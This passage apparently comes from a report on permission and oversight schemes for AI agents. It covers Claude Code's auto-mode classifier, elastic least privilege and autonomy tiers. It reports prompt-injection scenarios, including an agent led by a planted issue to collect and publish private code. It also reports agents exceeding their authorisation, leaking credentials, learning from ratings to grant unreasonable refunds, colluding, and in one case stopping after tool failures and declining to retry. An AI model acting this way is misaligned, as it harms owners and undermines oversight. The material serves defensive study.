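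Auto mode nonetheless blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did in the August experiment, stopping 937 of 1,053, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed. Having testers review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in these sessions and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as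 whether a repository is public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with every permission check turned off, the attacks succeeded on average only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted almost all the attacks without help, the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works.

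There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an April stress test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which automated approval missed some escalations. After the August results, the programmer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that an outside researcher later succeeded against auto mode in three or four of five runs, a very small sample.

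Auto mode became the default for several subscription plans on 14 August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A classifier that compares an agent's actions with the user's request can catch an agent that has drifted from that request as well as one that has been hijacked. But in auto mode, the agent and the classifier are both models from the same company. If a change in training gave both the same fault, the classifier might accept a harmful action that the agent proposed.

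### Putting a price on authority

A person can approve ten small requests that together give an agent far too much authority. Parkinson and colleagues observe that approval decisions seldom depend on what the agent already holds or how often it has asked. They propose elastic least privilege, which takes both into account by counting every permission above the agent's baseline against it.

The idea of pricing access dates from 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access to documents, with riskier access requiring more tokens. Later schemes added markets in risk tokens, penalties for overspending and budgets attached to roles. Their designers worried that people would find the decisions a burden, or would spend whatever remained before a budget expired. An agent can compare prices at every step without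 tiring, but it has no reason of its own to save tokens, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

Elastic least privilege sets three limits. The baseline is the set of permissions the agent gets for free. The envelope, which the agent's owner sets, limits what else the agent can buy. The ceiling rules out certain actions and combinations of permissions entirely. In the paper's example, it rules out deletion and administrative changes, as well as any session that combines untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change something outside. A session keeps each of these three properties until it ends, even after the agent loses the permission involved, because the agent may still remember, for example, private code that it can no longer open.

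Each extra permission has a power w, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The issuer also calculates a proximity multiplier,

m = 1 / (1 − q)

where q is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties m is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the third at any price. The agent then pays, for each minute,

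cost rate = m × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

with one term for every permission above the baseline. The factor h makes repeated requests more expensive. It is 1 for an agent that hasn't asked for anything recently, and each earlier request adds up to 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes. Refused requests count too.

More powerful permissions also have shorter leases:

longest lease = 60 minutes / w

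The agent can hold read access for an hour and write access for 20 minutes. This access uses units from a budget that holds up to 600 and refills at 5 a minute. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline. If the agent requests something within the envelope but has too few units left, the request goes to the owner, who may approve extra units for that purpose alone. The owner may also move a permission the agent often needs into the baseline.

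### How much authority the budget can buy

Let b be the budget at time t₀ and f the refill rate. Between t₀ and t₁ the budget gains at most f × (t₁ − t₀) from refilling, plus any credit the owner approves. It can never fall below zero, so

total cost ≤ b + f × (t₁ − t₀) + approved credit

Let e(t) be the total power of the permissions the agent holds above its baseline at time t. Neither m nor any h is ever below 1, so the cost rate is always at least e(t). It follows that

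∫ e(t) dt ≤ b + f × (t₁ − t₀) + approved credit

with the integral running from t₀ to t₁. Starting from a full budget and without extra credit, an agent can accumulate at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour. At the lowest possible prices, that would be enough for write access to five repositories for the whole hour. Over a long period the initial 600 matters less and less, and the average approaches at most 5 units, which is less than continuous write access to two repositories.

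The bound holds whatever the agent does, even after its goals have changed, but only if the issuer controls every route by which the agent can act. The token that the PocketOS agent found, for example, would not have counted against a budget. A mislabelled tool could also let an agent get past the ceiling, and an agent may slightly exceed the bound in the time it takes to withdraw a credential. The bound restates a result from the earlier work on budgets and roles. The multiplier and the rising deduction for repeated requests only tighten it in practice.

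The formula limits exposure, which is not the same as harm. An agent can copy a private repository in seconds or break a product with one minute of write access. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend putting irreversible actions in the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

### A build fix and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues work through two cases in a short simulation. They chose the settings to make the mechanism visible, so the results illustrate the formulas rather than measure how any agent behaves. The user owns one public repository and 48 private ones, and contributes to a second public repository. The agent's baseline is to read issues in the two public repositories. Strangers can write those issues, so every session starts with untrusted input and a multiplier of 1.5.

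In the first case the agent has to fix a failing build in the user's public repository. It leases read access to the code for 1.5 units a minute and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then asks for write access. Writing to a public repository counts as an outside channel, which raises the multiplier to 3, and the second request costs slightly more than the first. The combined rate is about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later the agent finishes and gives up both permissions, having spent

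6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

An agent that asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for the full 20 minutes would have accumulated 12 × 20 = 240 units. The comparison is a little generous, because that agent also keeps its permissions for eight minutes after the work is done. Releasing them after 12 minutes would have reduced its total to 144. So of the 147 units saved, 96 come from giving permissions back early and 51 from waiting to ask for write access.

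In the second case, the agent is summarising issues in the other public repository when it reads a planted instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. It then requests read access to one private repository a minute. The multiplier is 3 from the start, and the repeat factor reaches 2.97 by the eighth request, so the total rate climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. While making these requests, the agent also tries to open a pull request in the public repository, which would publish the code. The issuer refuses because the session would then have all three forbidden properties.

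The agent doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth repository. The issuer combines that request and the 21 that follow into a single question for the owner, who sees a request for 22 private repositories to summarise some issues. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes. It tries again to open a pull request, and the issuer refuses again because the session still counts as having accessed private data.

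The budget limited how much the agent could read, but the ceiling stopped the leak. Without the ceiling, eight repositories could have become public well before the budget ran out. The ceiling also restricts legitimate work, since the user needs an exception to have the same session move private code into a public repository. An attacker could deliberately use up the budget and leave too little for the user's own tasks. One strange question should be easier to judge than 22 ordinary ones, but nobody has yet tested whether owners would answer it correctly.

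### Whether agents respond to prices

In the build fix, the agent saves money because it notices the prices and acts on them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real models do this. The researchers ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried instructing the models to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure.

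The table gives results for four of the models. The first figure in each cell is the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The second is the share it completed without using a powerful tool.

| Model | Nothing added | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4%; 18.8% | 19.1%; 21.5% | 9.9%; 39.5% | 2.9%; 51.1% |
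| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0%; 5.5% | 5.5%; 14.2% | 3.9%; 19.9% | 1.7%; 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7%; 50.9% | 2.4%; 52.4% | 1.5%; 68.9% | 0.0%; 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5%; 11.9% | 1.1%; 14.7% | 0.7%; 30.0% | 0.9%; 20.0% |

Privilege labels halved Qwen3.5-397B's premature use of powerful tools, but the share of tasks it completed safely hardly rose. In most of the cases where the labels prevented premature use, the model tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction helped more because it told the model to retry. Labels showing each tool's response time did not improve any model's behavior, so the models were responding to the information about privilege and not just to extra text.

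Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks under any condition. It usually tried the three ordinary tools, reported that they had failed, and then stopped. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but an owner who wants to decide herself whether to grant more authority might prefer it.

The labels in this test were unusually helpful because their costs perfectly separated ordinary tools from powerful ones in every scenario. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers for two smaller models, most of the benefit remained. This also means that a model may follow a wrong label. The agents had no budget, so the costs were only information. How agents would behave if they lost permissions for overspending is still untested.

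## How an agent earns wider permissions

When a lease ends, the agent returns to its baseline permissions, however well it has worked. An owner who has checked the same agent's output for three months may reasonably want to check less of it. Schemes for reducing checks divide permissions into tiers. Each scheme is a state machine, meaning that the agent is always in one of a fixed set of tiers and moves up (promotion) or down (demotion) only by set rules. The designer has to decide what the agent may do in each tier, what evidence earns promotion, who authorises it and what triggers demotion.

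### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the states but not the rules for moving between them. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
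2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and acts.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a credential or wants to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

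Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is or which tools it has. A developer can let an agent with only a calculator run unsupervised, or require one with access to every tool to ask before each step. In practice, a permission tier usually sets both autonomy and tool access. For example, an agent that may only draft replies needs a person's approval to send them and holds no credential for sending.

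Under one proposal, an outside body would issue certificates that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who added a database tool would have to renew it. An owner could tell from this when an old assessment had lapsed, but not how an agent earns a higher level.

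Their method for measuring an agent's level doesn't answer that question either. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adds human involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that needs no help is rated level 5. It would get that rating even if it used far more access than it should, because the method measures how much help an agent needs to finish its tasks and not how much supervision it needs to be safe.

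### The Digital Apprentice rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, June 2026) supplies the missing rules for widening an agent's permissions. It gives the agent a separate tier for each skill, such as answering one kind of letter.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe people's work, without producing anything | Guides what the agent infers |
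| L0, sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Produce outputs intended for use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill alone, under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

To leave Pre-L0, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. For later promotions, the system divides the agent's outputs for that skill into windows of N consecutive outputs. The windows don't overlap, so no output counts twice. The correction rate in window W is

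ρ(W) = outputs that needed a human correction / N

After window t, the agent moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate has fallen since three windows earlier: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
- The correction rate is low: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ, where τ is a limit the organisation sets.
- If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, a large enough share of the window's outputs reach an acceptable score.
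- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system automatically demotes a skill when the skill's correction rate exceeds a second, higher limit, or when the system's uncertainty grows too high because the work looks unlike what the agent has handled before. To move up again, the agent has to meet every condition again and get a new authorisation.

### A promotion, a demotion and a second promotion

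Suppose the programmer's agent answers bug reports in her "website" repository. It is at L1, so she approves each reply before the agent posts it. Weber and Taneja don't give values for the window size or the limits, so the ones here are illustrative. A window is 50 replies. Promotion requires a correction rate of at most 4%, and a rate above 10% leads to demotion. At least 90% of replies must score 0.8 or more for quality.

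| Window | Corrections in 50 replies | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18% | No earlier window to compare |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | No earlier window to compare |
| 3 | 4 | 8% | No earlier window to compare |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | Promotion to L2 |
| 5 | 6 | 12% | Demotion to L1 |
| 6 | 3 | 6% | Stays at L1, rate above 4% |
| 7 | 2 | 4% | Stays at L1, rate no lower than in window 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4% | Eligible for L2 again |

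In window 4 the rate is below the 18% of window 1 and just within the 4% limit. If 46 of the 50 replies score at least 0.8, the share is 92%, which is enough. The programmer authorises the promotion, and the agent starts posting replies itself. She then moves the site to a new payment system. The agent keeps describing the old one, so she corrects six replies, and the system returns the agent to L1 without her approval. She can promote it again only after another 150 replies.

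Window 7 shows a flaw in the rule. The agent performed as well as in window 4, when it earned promotion, but the rule requires a correction rate strictly lower than three windows earlier. An agent that never needed a correction could not be promoted, because its rate could not fall below zero. An organisation could fix this by waiving the condition for an agent whose rate has stayed low.

### When the reviewer stops looking

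A tired reviewer is harder to deal with, because missed errors can make the agent appear to improve. Suppose the agent gets 10 of every 50 replies wrong and never improves, while the programmer catches 8 of the errors in the first window, 6 in the second, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth. The recorded error rate falls from 16% to 12%, 8% and finally 4%, which is within the limit. The agent then qualifies for promotion unless the missed errors show up in its quality score. Anthropic's testers showed this kind of decline in vigilance over a long session.

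Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking. They recommend monitoring the reviewer, with occasional planted errors to see whether she notices. If the programmer caught only one planted error in five, her two corrections in the last window would suggest about ten real errors. Adjusting for the catch rate makes the correction rate much more informative, but their promotion formula doesn't include this adjustment, so an organisation would have to add it.

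The correction rate becomes even less informative after promotion, because at L2 a person no longer reads everything. If the agent gets 10 of 50 replies wrong and the programmer happens to look at 5, she will find one error on average. One correction in 50 replies is a rate of 2%, far below the limit for demotion. Demotion therefore depends on the quality score, the check for unfamiliar work, or a random sample that somebody reads carefully.

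*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a design, used at Yahoo, that relies less on people's attention. A skill can have more autonomy as fixed scripts can check more of the organisation's rules for it, and the scripts can keep checking at the same standard after the skill is promoted. However, they cover only rules that someone can write as code, and Bakal's survey of 67 Yahoo engineers measured how helpful they found the system, not whether the autonomy it allowed was safe.

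### What the Digital Apprentice pilot tested

Weber and Taneja's pilot tested the quality of an agent's advice, using one collection of professional material and 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. One language model wrote the answers and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether an answer gave a clear next step. The average score rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 after the system had organised the material into examples of the professional's method and style.

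When the researchers then changed the topic, the average slipped only to 0.930, but the score for a clear next step fell to 0.770. Switching to a method that combines several candidate answers raised that score to 0.905 and the average to 0.957. A single overall score would have mostly hidden the problem, which is a good reason to track each quality separately.

The pilot didn't test whether the promotion rule is safe. It didn't move an agent between tiers or count harmful actions after a promotion. The scores also came before any human check, from the same model that ranked the candidate answers. Weber and Taneja present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism and don't claim a general result.

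### Trust in a skill and trust in an agent

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also assigns trust to each skill separately, using four levels. At the lowest, shadow, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At assist, a person approves each action. At autonomous-sampled, the agent acts and a person checks a sample of its actions. At full, it acts freely and people audit the record later. In the paper's example, a sales agent has full trust for judging whether a potential customer is worth pursuing but only shadow trust for negotiating contracts, even during the same call.

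The arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the agent assesses 900 customers with 9 errors and negotiates 100 contracts with 25 errors. Across all its work the error rate is

(9 + 25) / 1,000 = 3.4%

which would satisfy a 4% limit, although it gets a quarter of the contracts wrong. Under a single score for the whole agent, easy work would pay for permission to do hard work badly. With separate scores, the agent earns trust at 1% for the first skill and fails at 25% for the second.

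Separate records also fill up slowly. Under the correction-rate rule in the worked example, an agent must complete four windows of 50 outputs before it can first be promoted. A company that negotiates 20 contracts a year would need ten years to reach those 200 outputs. In effect, the rule limits promotion to frequent work, where review takes the most time and each mistake often does little harm.

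It makes sense to promote an agent one skill at a time, because its competence varies between skills, but to treat serious misconduct in any skill as a reason to restrict the whole agent. An agent's skills usually all run on the same model, so a bad goal may affect every one of them. If a sales agent begins to deceive customers about prices, for example, its owner has reason to distrust its contracts too. Owners also have reason to review permissions together, because an agent can earn each one honestly and still end up with a harmful combination.

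### Who raises a level, and what lowers it

In Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, as in the Digital Apprentice, only a person can raise an agent's level. Fixed code may lower it after a severe regression. The levels are written in files that the agents can read but not change, and separate code checks the level before an agent acts outside the company. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and large refunds always need approval, whatever the agent's record. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how ordinary successes and failures should affect a level, and they haven't tested the scheme. They suggest judging a trial mainly by how quickly an agent reaches full autonomy, which gives managers a reason to promote it early, though they would also check how often its work gets worse or has to be undone.

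*SoK* (2026), a survey of the packaged skills that people install in agents, proposes a stricter trigger. A skill that works reliably over several runs may move up to the top of four trust tiers, but a single safety violation moves it down. Weber and Taneja use a correction rate instead, so that ordinary noise doesn't move an agent back and forth between tiers. A rate suits minor mistakes, since a clumsy sentence in one reply out of 50 is no reason to demote an agent. The stricter trigger suits serious mistakes. If one reply in 50 published a customer's password, the correction rate would be 2%, and an agent judged only by that rate would keep its tier.

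*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, makes an agent's permissions depend on both its record and the kind of work. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as the standard that whoever assigns the work sets for a particular task. Agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a good reputation work with little intervention. An agent whose reputation is above a threshold can earn standing permissions for routine work that people can easily undo. In areas such as healthcare, an agent gets access only for the task at hand, whatever its reputation, and with a person's approval where appropriate.

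An agent keeps a permission only while it meets the required trust measures. If its reputation drops suddenly or a detector flags suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels its active tokens and those further down the chain of delegation. A service that checks only a token's signature will still accept a cancelled token.

An agent's reputation can be better or worse than it deserves. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills, which is close to the per-skill approach. An agent can lose reputation by carrying out a malicious user's instructions, so an audit has to separate the agent's failures from the user's. The proposal is not backed by experiments, and its strongest protection, immediate cancellation, works only if the measures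 detect the change in behaviour.

Official guidance is less specific. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Under the framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a revision in May. Weber and Taneja, who cite the framework, consider such guidance too high-level to fill the gap left by lists of autonomy levels. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That is a reason to have a named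 person authorise each promotion.

### How users promote agents informally

Many people already give agents more freedom over time, without tiers or thresholds. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code users. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

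Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention. But an interruption comes after the agent has begun to act, which is too late if its first call deletes a database.

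The longest uninterrupted turns are getting longer too. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

The rise in automatic approval may only partly reflect trust that agents earned through good work. Claude Code at the time asked for approval of each action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, says that some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have been readier to rely on the agent from the start. The approval data covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

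Anthropic concludes that users allow agents less freedom than the models can handle. This conclusion has the same weakness as measuring autonomy by how little help an agent needs, because the ability to finish a long task alone doesn't show that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

When users informally widen an agent's permissions, they usually have no process for narrowing them again. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share with a standing rule that allowed some commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A user who clicks "don't ask again" after one good day with the agent lets it run that command without asking until she remembers to change the setting. Claude Code's auto mode partly reverses this by ignoring rules broad enough to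 let the agent run any code, but those rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

### Why let agents earn permissions at all

The main benefit is that the programmer saves time. Reviewing 50 replies a week at two minutes each takes her 100 minutes. Reading a random tenth of them takes 10, and she can spend the time saved on requests that could do real damage. Anthropic reports that in team and enterprise accounts, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

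Earned autonomy also tests an agent on real work. Noyan's classifier handled only synthetic requests, while the programmer's agent has to answer whatever strangers post. At L1 she can still stop each reply, so the agent's mistakes do little harm while it builds a record on the kind of work it will do after promotion. How many good replies are enough proof is a separate, statistical question.

But a record can show that a permission is useful without showing that it is safe to hold all the time. In Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege, if an agent has leased the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, an audit proposes that the owner add it to the baseline. The proposal only starts a review, because they treat frequent use as evidence of need alone. The new baseline must stay within the ceiling and follow a further policy, which can forbid an agent from permanently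 holding a permission that is acceptable for a few minutes.

Suppose the programmer's agent does ten tasks a week, and eight of them need write access to her public repository for six minutes each. With leases, the agent holds write access for 48 minutes a week. Moving the permission into the baseline would extend that to all 10,080 minutes, 210 times as long, and save only eight requests. The permission would also no longer count against the agent's budget, which limits how much extra authority it can accumulate.

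Parkinson and colleagues' system has a less obvious drawback. With both public issues and public write access in the baseline, every session starts with two of the three forbidden properties. The issuer would then refuse all access to private code, even for tasks unrelated to the public repository.

If the requests are the problem, the owner can keep the lease and have the issuer grant it automatically, as elastic least privilege does within the envelope and budget. A permission belongs in the baseline mainly when the agent uses it almost constantly and could do little harm with it.

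Parkinson and colleagues also worry about additions that are reasonable one at a time but together give the agent far too much access. Their audit therefore flags for removal any baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used during a review period. Without such removals, the baseline gradually grows to include every permission the agent's tasks have needed, and the owner is again giving it a role.

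## How agents change after they have been trusted

The programmer promoted the agent that answers her bug reports based on how one model, with one set of instructions, memories and tools, handled the reports that arrived in those weeks. Any of these, including the kind of reports she receives, can change afterwards while the agent keeps its tier.

| What changes | How it happens | Who finds out |
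|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | The agent saves notes about past work and reads them in later tasks | Usually nobody, although the notes are there to read |
| Lessons from experience | The agent repeats what earned good feedback, or its developer retrains the model on the agent's own output | The developer knows about retraining, but nobody announces a lesson saved in memory |
| The context of a long task | Old messages and results pile up in the text the model reads at each step | Nobody, unless the user reads back through the session |
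| The model or its instructions | A provider replaces the model, or a developer edits the prompt | The provider or developer, and the owner only if they tell her |
| Tools | A server changes what it offers, or the agent writes or installs a tool | The host program, but not necessarily the owner |
| Tasks | People start asking for different work | The users, who have no reason to think the agent needs a new assessment |

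Researchers tested most of these routes in 2025 and 2026. They mostly used simulations and chose tasks likely to cause trouble, so their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary agents go wrong.

### Memories of ordinary work

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and includes details from them in its reply. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and each part of its memory has worked as designed.

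To measure this effect, the researchers paused an assistant after every 200 interactions and asked it the same 40 questions, without letting it save them, then repeated each question with its memory switched off. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer was safe without memory and the unsafe version could be traced to something the assistant had stored. In two invented offices, the rate of these answers rose to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that search widely through past interactions. For a system that favours recent exchanges, the rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The stress-test questions had already caused a failure in a pilot, which inflates the rates, but randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at a lower level.

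Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that run on a developer's own computer and keep their memory in plain files. They gave the agents 20 jobs that involved credentials and filled their memory with up to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) of harmless conversation. In all seven combinations of model and platform, leaks became more common as the memory grew. GPT-5.4 leaked a credential in 2 of the 20 jobs on one platform and 6 on the other. No agent reported that anything was wrong.

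The content of an agent's memories also affects how well it uses tools. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made tool calls worse in 38% to 83% of tests, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. According to *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), replies can stay well formed during this kind of decline. An owner who only skims the output may therefore miss it.

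### Lessons from success

Some agents deliberately learn from their own work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent complete three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarise the strategies that worked. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% with the summaries in its context. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references and decide for itself raised the rate only to 66.9%.

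An agent can learn bad behavior from a single good review. In a 100-round simulation of customer service, researchers tested an agent every 10 rounds, and its behavior was stable until round 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score had collapsed.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training protects an agent from such lessons. The researchers trained a small model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. Using the tool reduced the agent's reward by 0.7 units and reasoning without it by 0.2, while a correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Over five rounds, the agent met more and more easy problems, on which it could earn more by not using the tool, and a record of its rewards stayed in its context.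 Its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them from 59.2% to 45.2%. The same model without the extra training went from 45.2% tool use to 24.8%, so the trained model ended up using the tool less.

Skipping a maths tool is harmless in itself, but an agent could learn to skip a safety check in the same way if the check takes time and easy tasks rarely need it. Agents can also pick up habits from each other. Han and colleagues studied a game in which eight agents could collude. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, training at first reduced the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again as the agents saw colluders benefit.

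### Long tasks

Goal drift in the narrow sense means that an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this by having agents manage a simulated share portfolio. They told the agent, for example, to maximise profit, and gave it news stories and staff emails urging it to reduce carbon emissions. All four models drifted to some degree, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

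Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for 30 steps and found practically no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had a newer model take over the same session. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. If a company saves money by starting a task on a cheap model and finishing it on a better one, the better model could therefore continue the cheap model's mistakes.

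### Updates and new tools

An agent can also change because a provider replaces its model, possibly without notice, as Noyan warned about classifiers. Many providers offer a model name that always points to the newest version, and an owner who uses it may not notice when her agent changes. The update may improve most of the agent's work but remove a behavior she relied on.

Retraining on an agent's own output carries a similar risk. Shao and colleagues followed models that wrote their own coding exercises and trained on their attempts. The share of safe answers, measured every ten steps, gradually fell over 200 training steps. Further safety training on one such model raised its share only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

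Conversely, an update may not take effect. After 15 steps, Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions from maximising profit to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its standard mode consistently kept pursuing profit, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first. An owner who tightens an agent's instructions during a long session can't assume the agent is following the new ones.

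New tools change what an agent can do, even if it uses them for the same purposes. An MCP server can change its list of tools without any action by the owner, and some agents write their own tools. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave an agent a harmless task for which it might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. They then gave it a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere. Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. In another test, agents considered installing popular GitHub projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused to install 7.28% of the projects, and 69.0% when explicitly told to check for danger.

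### The same agent with different work

An agent's conduct can get worse even if the agent hasn't changed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering the 20 months to August 2001. Violations accumulated as the company approached collapse and its emails became more sensitive, even for a version of the assistant with no memory. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed the pattern to memory rather than to the change in the emails.

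*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and an unauthorised shortcut. No attacker was involved. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email using a contact record it already has. An agent that drifts beyond its authorisation also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

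Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of the tasks but overstepped its authority in 57.1% of runs, and it finished without overstepping in only 39.9%. Most tasks didn't require overstepping, since at least one run by some model succeeded within bounds on about 86% of those analysed. However, people who checked 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. The researchers kept a task only if their trial agents took a shortcut in at least two of eight runs, so the results show how agents behave on tasks where shortcuts are likely, not how common such tasks are.

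Cao and colleagues call this "authorization drift", but an agent that takes such a shortcut would have taken it on its first day if given the task. The effect on the owner can be much the same as drift, because the agent behaves worse after she has widened its permissions.

### Changed values or changed behaviour

None of these experiments shows that an agent acquired new values. Most changed only what the model read. In 40 cases written by Shao and colleagues, for instance, misleading records of past success in the models' memory led them to act against the interests of users or companies 71.8% of the time on average. The same models never did so without the records.

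The falling tool use that Han and colleagues measured has a similar explanation. The model did not change during the five rounds, so clearing its reward history should bring back the trained habit. Arike and colleagues explicitly make no claim about their agents' internal states. In the follow-up, some agents correctly named their new goal and bought the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones, which looks more like poor execution than a new aim.

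Self-training is the most plausible way for an agent's values to change, because it alters the model itself and the change carries into every later task. However, the researchers measured refusals and unsafe actions rather than values, and a model might refuse less only because it has become worse at recognising danger.

The distinction matters mainly for repair. An owner can delete a bad memory or start a new session, but if the model itself has changed, she needs a different model or an earlier version of the same one. The distinction matters less for limiting harm until the repair is made, because a leaked credential is just as useful to a thief however the agent came to leak it.

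### Drift among 695 incidents

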